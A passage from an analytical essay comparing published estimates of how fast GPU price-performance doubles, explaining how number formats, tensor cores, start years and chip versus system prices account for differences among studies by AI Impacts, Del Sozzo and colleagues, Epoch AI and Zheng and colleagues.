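FP32 and FP16 trends differ in Del Sozzo's data but not among the five chips. In the five-chip sample, every FP32 peak is about half the FP16 peak, so the growth rates are nearly identical. Del Sozzo's sample also includes chips from before 2016, which are listed at the same speed for both formats, and chips from 2017 to 2019, whose tensor cores worked in FP16 but not yet in FP32. Both groups make the FP16 trend steeper.

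The start year affects the doubling time more than anything else in the table except the use of ordinary cores, because starting in 2020 leaves out the one-time gain from tensor cores. Starting in 2020 also leaves only four chips, so the 3.58-year estimate is very uncertain.

Using whole-system prices instead of chip prices could also change the trend, although there is little data. Epoch AI used system prices in its chart of leading Nvidia hardware. For the four chips from the A100 onwards, these are about $24,900, $33,800, $41,900 and $55,600 per GPU. They give a doubling time of 2.4 years, compared with 3.6 years for chip prices. Nearly all of this difference comes from the A100, whose price doubles when the rest of the server is included. The A100 system price is based on the list price of Nvidia's own DGX server, while the others are outside estimates, so the comparison probably exaggerates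 the effect.

Zheng and colleagues provide an independent check on the effect of number formats. Their doubling time was 1.9 years in FP16 and 1.3 years in each GPU's shortest format, a difference of 0.6 years, compared with 0.7 years for the five chips.

### Where the studies really disagree

Many of the published doubling times measure different things, so they can all be right. AI Impacts measured how quickly the cheapest computing in shops was improving. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured improvement in one company's new data-centre products, and Epoch AI's 2026 study measured improvement in what the average dollar bought. A fall in the price of old gaming cards, for example, affects the AI Impacts trend but not the other two.

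Estimates of similar quantities are fairly close. Two estimates for FP16 without tensor cores, from AI Impacts' release prices and Epoch AI's 2022 data, are both 2.3 years. With tensor cores, Del Sozzo's estimate is 2.0 years and Zheng's is 1.9.

Some of the other gaps are too small for the data to resolve. The 95% interval for Epoch AI's FP16 trend is 1.7 to 3.6 years, which covers every estimate in the first table except the 5.1 and 3.8 years from AI Impacts. In 2022, Epoch AI wrote that a doubling time below two years or above three was implausible given its data. That judgement was based on FP32 speeds, so the later estimate of 1.7 years, which uses TPP, doesn't contradict it.

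The main substantive dispute is whether tensor cores and ordinary cores belong in one trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues have the better case when the aim is to measure past progress in AI chips. Epoch AI had already conceded much of their argument when it warned in its 2023 report that FP32 price-performance is biased against specialised chips. By that report's figures, the best gaming card in FP32, AMD's RX 7900 XTX, offers about a tenth as many operations per dollar as Nvidia's RTX 4090 does with 4-bit integers.

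The two sides are closer on future growth than on past growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that growth will continue at the rates they measured, because shorter number formats and multi-die chips may soon bring smaller gains. A forecaster who accepts their 41% for past growth would therefore still need a lower rate for the future, and none of these studies measures how much lower.
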